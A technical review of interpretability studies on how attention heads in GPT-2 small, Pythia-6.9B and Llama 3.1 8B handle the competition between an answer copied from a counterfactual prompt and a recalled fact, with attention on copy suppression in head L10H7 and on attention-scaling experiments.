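| L7H2 and L7H10 | Copied answer | Together 75% of layer 7's positive contribution |
| L9H6 and L9H9 | Copied answer | Together 65% of layer 9's contribution |
| L10H0 and L10H10 | Copied answer | Among the strongest in the network |
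| L10H7 | Fact | 33% of the network's total negative contribution |
| L11H10 | Fact | 37% of the network's total negative contribution |

Among the attention heads that reduce the copied answer's lead over the recalled fact, L10H7 and L11H10 account for about 70% of the reduction. In layer 10, two strong copying heads partly cancel L10H7's contribution to the attention block's total. Layer 11 has no copying head of that strength. Ortu and colleagues conclude that L10H7 and L11H10 explain why the last attention block reduces the copied answer's lead.

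In Pythia-6.9B, the main heads that favour the fact are L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8. Campregher and colleagues list L15H17 as the strongest head favouring the counterfactual answer. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the finding that a few specialised heads handle the competing answers.

When Ortu and colleagues removed L10H7 and L11H10 together from GPT-2 small, the number of prompts on which the fact wins fell from 413 to 65 (4.13% to 0.65%). Campregher and colleagues instead set these heads' attention from the last position to the attribute position to zero, and the fact again won on 65 prompts. Either the two teams performed the same operation under different names, or what these heads attend to elsewhere in the prompt has little effect on the result.

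### Both groups attend to the false answer

Ortu and colleagues found that all the heads with large effects, whether they favour the fact or the counterfactual answer, attend from the last position mainly to the attribute position. They report the same pattern in Pythia-6.9B. Heads that favour "Paris" might have been expected to attend to "Eiffel Tower" instead, because in Geva and colleagues' account of recall, late heads extract the fact from the subject position.

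The copying heads have to attend to the position of "Rome" to copy it. For L10H7 and L11H10, attention alone does not show what they do, because the vector at that position can also contain information from earlier words, including "Eiffel Tower". A head could in principle use that information to favour "Paris".

L10H7 and L11H10 probably favour the fact mainly by lowering the logit of the counterfactual token ("Rome") rather than raising that of the factual token ("Paris"). L10H7 lowers the counterfactual token's logit by 1.13 and L11H10 lowers it by 1.05, the largest reductions by any heads in the network. Their scores for the factual token are below the average for the two layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the counterfactual token may be easier for a head to learn than raising the factual one.

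L10H7 lowers "Rome" more than L11H10 does but has the smaller share of the negative margin, so it must also give "Paris" a lower score than L11H10 does. If L11H10 left "Paris" unchanged, L10H7 would have to lower it by about 0.2. One possible reason is that the factual token is often in the prompt too, inside subjects such as "Honda Aviator", and a head that acts against copying in general could lower it there as well.

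If L10H7 and L11H10 do not supply "Paris", other components must, since its average logit reaches about 15 by the final layer. Ranking heads by their effect on the margin is a poor way to find these components. In the study by Lv and colleagues, for example, L9H8 carries a country's name to the last position. Such a head may add nothing directly to the capital's score, so its contribution to the margin could be close to zero even though recall depends on it. A head that favours the fact in this ranking therefore does not necessarily recall it.

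### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied L10H7 on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression*. They call heads that mainly reduce a model's confidence in particular tokens "negative heads". Earlier research had found such heads on narrow tasks, where they made the correct answer less likely for no obvious reason. Olsson and colleagues, for example, had described "anti-induction" heads, which make a model less likely to complete repeated sequences.

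McDougall and colleagues explain what L10H7 does with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. **Attention.** L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. **Suppression.** L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including "war", more likely.

In the Redefine prompt, the heads in layers 7 and 9 have already raised the score of "Rome" at the last position when layer 10 begins. L10H7 would attend to "Rome" because the residual stream predicts it, and would lower its score. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so L10H7 cannot respond to what L10H0 and L10H10 add, but L11H10 can because it is one layer later.

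A copying head and a copy-suppressing head can attend to the same word for different reasons. An induction head attends to "Rome" because "Rome" followed an earlier "in". L10H7 attends to it because other components have made it a likely next word. If nothing earlier in the model predicted "Rome", copy suppression would draw little of L10H7's attention to it.

### Evidence from the head's weights

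McDougall and colleagues tested steps 2 and 3 directly on the model's weights. Leaving out bias terms, an attention head works with two matrices, W_QK and W_OV. For a head at position *i* that reads position *j*,

raw attention score = x_i · (W_QK x_j)

output from position *j* = A · W_OV x_j,

where x_i and x_j are the normalised vectors at the two positions, and A is the attention weight that the head computes from its raw scores. W_QK therefore determines where the head attends, and W_OV what it adds as a result.

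To test suppression, the researchers imagined that L10H7 attends to one token and nothing else. They then computed the change in every logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E).

W_E is the embedding matrix, and MLP₀ is the first MLP block. The researchers apply MLP₀ to each token because later layers receive the token only after that block has processed it. The result is a table with about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. The column for "Rome" gives the change in each logit when the head attends to "Rome". If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for "Rome" in that column should be among the lowest.

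For 84.70% of tokens, the entry for the token itself was among the ten lowest in its column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. The first test is stricter, because the lowest 5% covers some 2,500 tokens. The pattern also holds in real text: when L10H7 gave a token a large attention weight, that token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

Ortu and colleagues' scores cover only two tokens, so they cannot show whether a head suppresses the copied answer or promotes the fact. These results point to suppression, because L10H7 lowers the logit of the token it attends to more than those of nearly all other tokens.

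For the attention step, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as x_i to represent a stream that strongly predicts that token. They compared it with every token in the vocabulary as a possible x_j. The predicted token received the highest attention score in 95.72% of cases.

This result could arise simply because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output words. A head that merely matched similar vectors would then match a prediction of "Rome" to the word "Rome". To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction with the vector, taken after the first MLP block, for a word present at the current position. The matches became much weaker, so L10H7 responds more to predicted words than to repeated ones. The researchers acknowledge that this idealised setup does not fully capture how the head attends in real text.

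Neither matrix test uses a sentence that could be true or false, so the tests show that L10H7 can suppress a word without any information about whether the word is correct. But they don't rule out that the surrounding sentence changes how strongly the head suppresses the word.

### How much of the head's behaviour is this?

McDougall and colleagues also measured what L10H7 does on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They replaced the head's output with its average and looked for where the model's predictions became worse. The 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect accounted for half its benefit. In a sample of these, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

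A case counted only if a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7 acted, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten words whose scores the head lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", L10H7 lowers the score of a repeated "Adobe", which makes the correct next word, "passwords", more likely.

In a further experiment, the researchers stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. They kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at the current position. Of that output, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token. They then calculated

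share explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(removed).

D(stripped) is the average KL divergence between the normal model's predictions and its predictions with the stripped-down head. D(removed) is the same measure after replacing the head's direct effect with its average. The share would be 100% if the stripped-down head gave exactly the normal predictions.

The stripped-down version of L10H7 retained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the output retained 81.1%, and restricting only the attended tokens retained 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the stripped-down version retained 88.1%. Copy suppression is therefore the head's main function on ordinary text, but it leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

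There is less evidence for L11H10. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post accompanying the paper, that L11H10 also suppresses copying, but to a lesser extent. On Redefine prompts, however, L11H10 has the larger share of the negative margin, so the detailed account of L10H7 may not cover everything L11H10 does there.

Removing copying heads also weakens copy suppression, which offsets part of the effect. McDougall and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small with the same kind of sentence as the TransformerLens tutorial, in which John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model should name "John" as the recipient. Three heads copy "John" to the last position. When the researchers removed them, later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress and so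 lowered the score for "John" less. Other heads, called backup heads, began to raise that score only after the removal.

Removing L9H6 and L9H9 on a Redefine prompt should also shrink the margin by less than expected from their attribution scores, but the 39% figure comes from the task with names and may not apply here.

### What happens when the statement is true?

Ortu and colleagues say that the "factual mechanism" is concentrated in the fact-favouring heads, but also that these heads work by penalising the counterfactual token. Campregher and colleagues note that this leaves open whether the heads suppress only answers that conflict with what the model has learned, or all copied answers, true or false.

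The original prompts cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the answer in the statement is always false. Campregher and colleagues therefore replaced it with the true one:

> Redefine: The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Eiffel Tower is in

They multiplied the fact-favouring heads' attention to the stated answer by a factor α. General copy suppression should have lowered the score for "Paris" even though it was correct, while a selective mechanism should have left it unchanged.

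The share of correct answers fell steadily as α increased. In GPT-2 small, it was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at α = 10, and most of the wrong answers were "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

A large α might also damage the model in ways unrelated to suppression. Campregher and colleagues tested this on the original false statements by changing other, randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small. Up to α = 10, the model still mostly gave the counterfactual token. This makes general damage a less likely explanation for the fall, though they describe no similar control for true statements.

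Boosting the same heads on false statements makes the fact win far more often, but this doesn't show that the heads are selective. A head that lowers true and false copies by the same amount could also produce this difference. In the invented example below, the head's only effect is to lower the stated answer by 1 at α = 1, by 5 at α = 5 and by 10 at α = 10.

| Statement | Token | Logit at α = 1 | Logit at α = 5 | Logit at α = 10 |
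|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "Rome" | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| False | "Paris" | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| False | "the" | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| True | "Paris" | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| True | "the" | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With the false statement, "Rome" has lost its lead by α = 5 because "Paris" was close behind. With the true statement, copying and recall both support "Paris", so it starts further ahead of the next token. It is still the top token at α = 5 and falls behind "the" only at α = 10. The difference at α = 5 therefore doesn't show that the head suppresses only false answers.

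Campregher and colleagues' test therefore counts against purely selective suppression, but it doesn't show that the heads suppress true and false answers equally. Testing that would require comparing a head's contribution to "Paris" after the true statement with its contribution to "Rome" after the false one, both at α = 1. If the heads perform copy suppression, their effect might even be stronger on the true answer, since L10H7 attends more to words the model already predicts.

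The results on false statements also suggest that the heads remove an answer without supplying another. At α = 10, GPT-2 small gave neither "Rome" nor "Paris" in 45% of cases where the subject did not contain the true answer.

### Do the heads also reward copied facts?

*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* instead describes the heads as "copy regulators" that penalise copied counterfactuals and reward copied facts. This seems to contradict Campregher and colleagues, who found that boosting the heads can stop the model from repeating a true statement.

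The two findings are compatible if "reward" refers to the outcome of the competition. A head that lowers the logit of "Rome" makes every other token more likely, including a true answer that the model copies from elsewhere in the prompt. For example, if the prompt falsely names another maker for the "Honda Aviator", a head that suppresses that maker makes "Honda" more likely, and the model can copy "Honda" from the subject. The head would then favour a copied fact without raising the logit of "Honda".

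They conflict if "reward" means that the heads directly raise the logit of a true answer when they attend to it. Multiplying what a head adds from that position by the factor α cannot make a positive contribution negative. Boosting heads that raised "Paris" should therefore make the model repeat the true statement more reliably, unless later layers or the final normalisation reversed the effect, but Campregher and colleagues found that the model repeated it less reliably.

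The description in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* fits either meaning. Evidence from McDougall and colleagues makes the direct meaning less plausible, at least for L10H7, which lowers the score of most tokens it attends to. But their matrix tests use single tokens out of context. In a full prompt, the vector at the stated answer might also encode whether that answer fits the subject, and a head could respond to that. Measuring each head's contribution to the stated answer in true and false statements would also test this.

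For now, "copy-suppressing head" is the best-supported description of L10H7 and a reasonable one for L11H10. In Pythia-6.9B, the evidence comes from the heads' attention to the attribute position and the true-statement test, and doesn't include a weight analysis like the one for L10H7. Copy suppression may also be narrower in that model, because the strongest directions in L20H18's output relate to places and languages, which suggests that the head specialises in certain kinds of answer.

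### One head in two tasks

L10H0 is one of the heads that favour the copied answer in the Redefine prompt. But Lv and colleagues found that in ordinary recall it had one of the two largest positive effects on the correct answer. For "the capital of France is", L10H0 carries "France" to the last position, and a late MLP block turns it into "Paris".

L10H0 carries information about an earlier word to the last position in both prompts, so its roles are opposite only in their effect on the true answer. In the Redefine prompt, that word is "Rome", a possible answer, so L10H0 directly increases the margin. In the question about France, the word is an intermediate step towards the answer.

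The methods also differ, since attribution measures only L10H0's direct effect on the scores, while Lv and colleagues' path patching also captured its contribution through later MLP blocks. If L10H0 brings some information about the subject to the last position in a Redefine prompt, it could support "Paris" indirectly while raising "Rome" directly, and the attribution score would include only the support for "Rome".

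L10H7 may also help with recall in the question about France. By layer 10, the model has begun to predict "France", which is in the prompt, so L10H7 should attend to it and lower its score, which would make "Paris" more likely.

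## What happens when attention to the counterfactual token or the subject is changed?

In GPT-2 small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 attend from the last position to the attribute position. Multiplying these two attention weights by five raises the share of Redefine prompts on which the model favors the fact over the counterfactual answer from 4% to about half. Most of the added cases are prompts whose subject contains the true answer. A similar change has much less effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers have hardly tested changing attention to the subject.

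### How attention scaling works

*Attention scaling* changes one of a head's attention weights after the softmax, the step that makes the weights sum to one:

A_ij ← α · A_ij.

Here, A_ij is the weight that the head gives to position *j* when it computes its output for position *i*. In the Redefine prompt, *i* is the last position and *j* is the attribute position. The researcher chooses the factor α.

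The head's output at *i* is the sum of A_ij · W_OV x_j over all positions *j*. Scaling changes only one term of this sum, so

new output = old output + (α − 1) · A_ij · W_OV x_j.

At α = 1 nothing changes, at α = 0 the head adds nothing from "Rome", and at α = 5 it adds five times as much from "Rome" as it normally does.

Suppose a head gives "Rome" a weight of 0.5 and two other positions weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and that its attention to "Rome" lowers that token's score by 1. Setting α = 5 raises the weight on "Rome" to 2.5 and the reduction to 5. The other two weights stay the same, so the three now sum to 3. Normal attention cannot produce this because softmax weights never exceed 1. Even if the head attended only to "Rome", it would lower the score by just 2.

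Ortu and colleagues' formula sets the attention weight equal to α, but they describe α as a multiplier when they report the experiment. Campregher and colleagues and Dotsinski and colleagues both write the rule as a multiplication. The difference matters because setting the weight to 5 would ignore how much the head originally attended to "Rome".

Dotsinski and colleagues also call the boost (α = 5) an "ablation", although that word usually means removing a component (α = 0).

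### How often the fact wins

Ortu and colleagues tried α = 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the value that produced the most factual answers, which was 5 for both models. In GPT-2 small, this raised the factual answer's share of wins from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, scaling the weights of three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised it from 30% to 50%.

They call the result remarkable because it requires changing only two of GPT-2 small's 33,264 attention weights, or three of 270,848 in Pythia. The GPT-2 total is for a 21-token prompt, which gives each of the 144 heads 231 weights. But the two changes are large. L10H7 and L11H10 normally lower the score of "Rome" by 1.13 and 1.05. If all of this reduction comes from the attribute position, α = 5 increases the combined reduction from 2.18 to 10.9. By comparison, the attention blocks that contribute most to the copied answer each add about 1.3 to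 the margin.

The real effect may be smaller than calculated, because L11H10 runs after L10H7. If L11H10 suppresses copying in the same way, it will attend less to "Rome" once the boosted L10H7 has lowered that token's score, so its factor of 5 will multiply a smaller attention weight.

Campregher and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and counted the factual answers at each value of α. The last column of the table shows what an initial weight of 0.5 would become.

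| α | Prompts won by the fact | Share | A weight of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 0.65% | 0 |
| 1 | 412 | 4.12% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1,377 | 13.77% | 1 |
| 5 | 5,032 | 50.32% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5,274 | 52.74% | 5 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70% | 50 |

The count at α = 0 is the same as with both heads removed. The count is highest at α = 10, but only 242 prompts higher than at α = 5.

The last column is only a guide because the starting weights vary between prompts, but it suggests that much of the effect requires attention weights above 1, which the model could never produce. A starting weight of 0.5 reaches 1 at α = 2, where the fact wins on about 14% of prompts.

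At α = 100, the fact wins almost as rarely as when the heads contribute nothing from "Rome", but for a different reason. Campregher and colleagues find that the model becomes unstable and gives other answers. The normalisation helps to explain this. If *w* is the vector that a head adds and *x* is the rest of the stream, then norm(*x* + *cw*) approaches norm(*w*) as the number *c* grows, so the contributions of all other components shrink towards zero. The normalised stream then consists mainly of the output of heads that lower the score of "Rome", which gives little indication of the right answer.

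### Is the effect specific to these heads?

A large α might change the answer regardless of which heads a researcher chose. As a control, Campregher and colleagues chose random heads in the same layers and repeated the test with four random seeds. GPT-2 small still mostly copied the counterfactual token up to α = 10. Above 10, it sometimes gave neither the copied nor the recalled answer.

This rules out the idea that scaling any head in layers 10 and 11 produces the result. However, a random head may give "Rome" a weight close to zero, so multiplying that weight by ten would have little effect. The random heads may also include the copying heads L10H0 and L10H10, which are in the same layer as L10H7, and boosting those would make "Rome" more likely. A stricter control would use heads that attend to "Rome" as strongly as L10H7 does, or add a random vector of the same length as the one the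 scaling adds.

The faulty selection of prompts does not explain the effect either. On their cleaned set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues obtained these results with L10H7 and L11H10:

| Answer | Unmodified | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual token | 304 | 2,722 |
| Counterfactual token | 5,794 | 3,177 |
| Neither | 0 | 199 |

They report that the fact's share rose from 4.98% to 46.15%, excluding prompts where the model gave neither the fact nor the counterfactual. After the change, the model gave the fact on about 45% of all 6,098 prompts.

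### What replaces the copied answer?

When the heads push "Rome" out of first place, the token that replaces it may not be "Paris". To examine this, Campregher and colleagues split the original prompts by whether the subject contains the true answer, as "Honda Aviator" does.

| GPT-2 small at α = 10 | Prompts | Factual token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject contains the answer | 6,229 | 71% |
| Subject does not contain the answer | 3,771 | 23% |

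In the second group, 45% of the predictions were neither of the two answers, which leaves about 32% for the counterfactual token.

Multiplying these shares by the number of prompts gives about 4,420 factual answers in the first group and 870 in the second, which together are close to the overall count of 5,274. So about five out of six factual answers at α = 10 came from prompts where the model could have copied the fact from the subject. The overall figure of about 50% therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the data, and would have been closer to 23% without prompts of this kind.

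The researchers boosted what L10H7 and L11H10 read at the false answer but left what the heads read at the subject at its normal strength. The boost therefore adds no suppression of a name such as "Honda", which makes copying from the subject easy.

Part of the 45% may come from the many prompts that GPT-2 small did not complete with the fact even without a false statement. If scaling removes the false statement's influence on such a prompt, the model may give its original answer, which is neither "Rome" nor "Paris". In the cleaned data, only 199 of 6,098 prompts (about 3%) ended with neither answer, which fits this explanation. But that result is for α = 5 and includes both kinds of subject, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

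A breakdown by subject area shows the same dependence on names. Dotsinski and colleagues scaled the two heads by 5 on the original GPT-2 prompts and found that the model gave the fact more often than the false answer in only three areas: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. The first two are the areas where product names usually reveal the maker. In all other areas, the model still mostly copied the false answer.

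Pythia-6.9B depends less on such names. When the subject does not contain the answer, scaling attention raises the fact's share from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues find a much smaller gap between prompts with and without the answer in the subject than in GPT-2 small, and they take this as a sign that Pythia recalls more facts. On prompts that require recall, Pythia is the better example of a boost that brings out a stored fact, but its gain of about 10 percentage points is only half of the 20 that Ortu and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

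### Changing attention to the subject

There is very little direct evidence on how changing attention to the subject affects the answer. Ortu, Campregher, Dotsinski and their colleagues all scaled attention to the attribute position, but none of them reports the same test at the subject. Jin and colleagues blocked attention to the country in false statements about capitals, which made the true answer less likely. The true answer therefore partly depends on attention to the country in these statements, but the test doesn't show whether stronger attention would make the model recall the fact more often.

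Scaling attention to the subject in L10H7 and L11H10 would be a poor test. Both heads attend mainly to the attribute position, so they probably put little weight on the subject. Multiplying a weight of 0.02 by α = 5 raises it to only 0.1. L10H7 also lowers the score of most tokens that it attends to, so when the subject contains the true answer, as in "Honda Aviator", stronger attention to the subject could make that answer less likely.

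A better test would begin with heads that carry information about the subject. In GPT-2 small, L9H8 is a candidate, since Lv and colleagues found that it brings the country's name to the last position in questions about capitals. Researchers would then have to make several choices:

- **Which mention to scale.** The subject appears in both sentences. Only the first mention comes before the false answer, but the vectors at the second can contain information about that answer, because attention can carry it there.
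- **Which tokens to scale.** A name may take several tokens. The last one often has the most enriched vector, but for "Windows Media Player" the important one was "Windows".
- **Which prompts to use.** If the name contains the answer, stronger attention might increase copying from the subject instead of recall.

The result would also depend on what the head can do with the information. If a head carries "Eiffel Tower" to the last position and a later MLP block turns it into "Paris", scaling the head would help only if the block responds to the stronger signal. Reporting the scores of both answers would also be important, because a rise in "Paris" with little change in "Rome" would be evidence for stronger recall. Scaling at the attribute position does not provide that evidence.

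### A single head in questions about capitals

Yu and colleagues scaled the whole output of one head, so their experiment does not separate what the head reads at the subject from what it reads elsewhere. They found a head that could change the answer in most of their prompts.

Their 62,992 prompts pair countries with false capitals, such as Poland with London. The model writes a full sentence, and the researchers check whether the sentence contains the false capital from the prompt or the true one it learned in training.

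They first looked at how often the countries and cities appear in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents on which the Pythia models were trained. They sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency and found three patterns:

- The more often a country appears in the training data, the more often the model gives its true capital.
- The more often the *false* capital appears, the less often the model copies it. It is less likely to copy "Beijing" than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia.
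- Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, give the true capital more often. The change begins with the most frequent countries and extends to rarer ones as the models grow.

The pattern for false capitals is less obvious than the pattern for countries, because copying a word does not require any knowledge about it. The model may be less likely to copy "Beijing" because it strongly associates the city with China. However, frequent names also differ from rare ones in other ways, and the researchers did not train models on altered data, so their results show a correlation but do not establish that frequency causes the difference.

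Yu and colleagues then searched Pythia-1.4B for heads that influence the choice. They took 100 prompts on which the model gave the true capital and 100 on which it gave the false one, with equal numbers from each frequency group. They used logit attribution to find candidate heads, scaled each candidate's output, and selected the "memory head" and the "in-context head" that changed the answers most in the intended direction.

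The memory head is L15H7, which they write as 15.7. They multiply its value vectors, the vectors that the head sums using its attention weights, by a factor α. If r is the head's normal output, then

new output = α · r = r + (α − 1) · r.

This has the same form as the rule for a single weight, but it applies to everything the head reads. Scaling the value vectors also changes the head's output at every position in the prompt, so later heads may read altered vectors from earlier positions.

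The most effective factor was −0.7, which does more than switch the head off. If L15H7 normally adds 1 to the score of "Warsaw", it now subtracts 0.7, a change of −1.7. On the full dataset, the share of answers with the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the true capital fell from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% instead of 86.2%.)

Scaling the same head up had far less effect, raising the share of true capitals only from 43% to about 50%. The figures for the full dataset do not match Campregher and colleagues' statement that the factual share never exceeded 20% when Yu and colleagues strengthened such heads in this study.

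Scaling up the in-context head raised the share of false capitals by 12 points and lowered the share of true capitals by about 20, so more answers were neither.

Switching the model to the false capital is much easier than switching it to the true one. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks hold much of the stored knowledge, so changing attention alone may not be enough to strengthen recall. The prompt also favors the false capital because it already contains "London", which other heads can copy when L15H7 lowers the score for "Warsaw". Even if L15H7 raises the score for "Warsaw", that score still has to exceed the one for "London".

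The Redefine results fit this explanation. GPT-2 small gives the fact most often when the subject contains it, since the model then has a second word to copy once the heads have suppressed the false answer. In both studies, suppressing one answer works best when the prompt contains the other.

Scaling L15H7 by −0.7 also removed the effect of frequency, so the model copied the false capital about equally often for frequent and rare countries. Scaling up the in-context head left the frequency effect in place and hardly increased copying when the false capital was a common name. This suggests L15H7 contributes to the model's preference for well-known capitals, whereas the in-context head only counteracts it.

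Yu and colleagues decomposed the head's weight matrix into its strongest output directions and found that many of the tokens those directions favour are geographical words. The head therefore does not seem to represent truth in general. A different memory head had similar effects when scaled, but its directions were harder to interpret, so geography does not fully explain such heads.

They also tried both heads on CounterFact with the factors they had chosen for capitals, but the intervention failed. The shares of true and false answers both fell, and the model gave more answers that were neither. One of their examples has the subject "Apple A5", which contains the true answer, so this test may also have involved copying from the subject.

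Ortu and colleagues suggest that their own intervention could increase factual answers more because they selected heads on prompts about many topics, phrased the prompts differently and changed only the attention to the false answer. The last difference could matter considerably, since a head may read useful information at one position and unhelpful information at another, and scaling its whole output strengthens both.

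### Changing several heads together

L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of "Rome", while heads such as L9H6 and L9H9 raise it. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* tests the effect in GPT-2 of boosting heads like the first pair and weakening heads like the second. Boosting several fact-favouring heads together can have a "synergistic effect" on factual accuracy, and suppressing copying heads increases it further.

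Synergy here means that combining the changes produces more factual answers than one would expect from their separate effects. This can happen even if the heads don't interact. The invented example below assumes that boosting either head lowers the margin by 3, and that suppressing a copying head lowers it by another 3.

| Prompt | Starting margin | One head boosted | Both heads boosted | Both boosted, copying head suppressed |
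|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Prompts won by the fact | | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The boosts change the winning answer on two prompts when combined, but on none when applied separately. Their effects on the margin add up, and they seem synergistic only because the count ignores changes that don't reverse the winner. To find out whether the heads interact, researchers would have to check whether the combined change in the margin is larger than the sum of the separate changes.

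Each change may also contribute less in combination than it would alone, because weakening copying heads leaves less for L10H7 to suppress. The combination can still raise accuracy, as the reproduction found.

Weakening copying heads can be enough to bring out the true answer without a boost, as when Jin and colleagues removed the heads that favour the false capital from GPT-2 XL. But that model gave the true capital more than half of the time even before the removal, so it needed a smaller shift toward the fact than GPT-2 small does.

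### Llama 3.1 8B

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head with a large contribution to the margin, L27H20, which favours the copied answer. The contributions that favour the fact are spread over more heads, and the strongest are L28H15 and L31H14. In separate interventions, the researchers switched off L27H20 (α = 0) and boosted L28H15 and L31H14 (α = 5).

Both had only a mild effect. The researchers report a single result for them, a rise in the fact's share of wins from 15% to 22%. They also tried α = 50 for the two fact-favouring heads but report no separate figure for it. In GPT-2 small, by comparison, the boost raised the fact's share by more than 40 points.

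The same α produces boosts of different strengths because scaling multiplies what a head already contributes, and the fact-favouring heads in Llama contribute little. With α = 5, a head that lowers "Rome" by 0.2 would lower it by 0.8 more, while L10H7 would lower it by about 4.5 more. A fairer comparison would choose α separately for each model so that the boosts change the margin by the same amount.

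L27H20 does contribute a lot, so the weak effect of switching it off needs a different explanation. "Rome" may lead by too much for one head to matter, or other copying heads may supply most of the remaining lead. Later heads may also compensate for the loss, as McDougall and colleagues observed in GPT-2 small.

Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may spread the work over more heads, or that the logit lens may have failed to find the specialised ones. The second explanation is plausible because they selected heads by their direct contributions to the two scores, which would miss a head that only affects where L27H20 attends.

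Llama may still have a compact mechanism for the choice, even though these three heads have a weak effect. The single direction that Minder and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 may be one, although they used different prompts.

### What a changed winner proves about a head

If scaling a head makes the model answer "Paris", the head's output can change the answer, and later layers do not cancel the change. Attribution alone cannot establish this because it does not measure how later layers respond.

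But part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the heads. They selected L10H7 and L11H10 because these heads lower "Rome" more than any others. Multiplying this negative contribution by five lowers "Rome" further, and with a large enough multiplier another token will score higher. Subtracting a multiple of the output vector for "Rome" from the stream at the last position could have a similar effect without involving any head. "Paris" might score highest there too, even though no part of the model had recalled the fact more strongly.

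The ablation is more informative about normal behaviour. Since the fact's wins fell from 413 to 65, L10H7 and L11H10 were necessary for the fact to win on at least 348 of those 413 prompts, or 84%. Those 348 prompts are only about 3.5% of the full dataset. On nearly all the others, "Rome" wins with or without the two heads, which usually reduce its lead without changing the answer. The 50% at α = 5 therefore does not mean that they normally decide which answer wins.

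The number of wins also depends on how close the two answers were to begin with. A head that lowers the margin by 1 changes many answers if most margins are around 0.5, and none if they are all above 3. The same head could therefore seem important on one dataset and unimportant on another, even if it lowers the margin by the same amount on both.

Smaller changes would show more clearly what the heads do in the unmodified model. At α = 0.9 and α = 1.1, the weights stay close to their normal values, so the later layers still receive vectors similar to their usual inputs. The difference between the margins at these two settings, divided by 0.2, estimates how much the margin changes per unit of α, including the response of later layers. Measuring the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" separately would show how much of this change comes from suppressing the copied answer and how much from promoting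 the fact.

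## Do the layers and heads stay the same when the prompt changes?

The two answers still compete mainly in the later layers when the prompt's wording changes, but the wording strongly affects which answer wins and by how much. In GPT-2 small, the fact wins on 5% of Redefine prompts but on about half of similar prompts that end in a question. The strongest heads in GPT-2 small favour the same answer under every opening and for every kind of answer that researchers have tried. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads matter only for certain kinds of answer, and a few switch which answer they favour.

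### Replacing the repeated sentence with a question

To remove the repetition that makes copying easy in a Redefine prompt, Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question. For the running example, the prompt would be:

> Redefine: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Where is the Eiffel Tower? Answer:

They wrote the questions with a version of Google's T5 language model fine-tuned for that purpose. As with the Redefine prompts, they kept a prompt for a given model only if that model answered the question correctly without the false statement. This left 4,329 prompts for GPT-2 small, 8,145 for Pythia-6.9B and 9,447 for Llama 3.1 8B.

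The table compares GPT-2 small's answers with those on the cleaned Redefine prompts, before and after scaling the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer by α = 5.

| Prompt | α | Factual token | Counterfactual token | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 1 | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Redefine | 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | 1 | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

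In the unmodified model, the fact's share is 4.98% on Redefine prompts and 49.8% on questions. Rewording the prompt as a question therefore raises the fact's share about as much as scaling the two heads does on the original prompt, where it reaches 46%.

The two sets contain different prompts, so part of the difference could come from selection. If all 4,329 questions came from the Redefine set, the fact would have won on at most 304 of them in the original wording, or 7%. But the researchers also added some prompts from CounterFact, and the original result for those is unknown. GPT-2 small also had to recall each fact in two wordings, which favours facts it recalls reliably.

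When the question was combined with scaling, the model chose the fact on 94% of the prompts where it chose either answer. This figure excludes 1,403 prompts where it chose neither, and it chose the fact on only about 64% of all 4,329 prompts. The model chose the copied answer on 1,996 fewer prompts, but it chose the fact on only 593 more. On Redefine prompts, it chose the copied answer on 2,617 fewer and the fact on 2,418 more.

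Dotsinski and colleagues take the many other answers as further evidence that the two heads suppress copying rather than strengthen recall. The question format probably contributes to these other answers too. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", the next word is likely to be a place, but an answer to a question can begin in many ways, for example with "The" or "It". Once the heads have made "Rome" less likely, such words may rank above "Paris".

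### Where literal copying leads in a question

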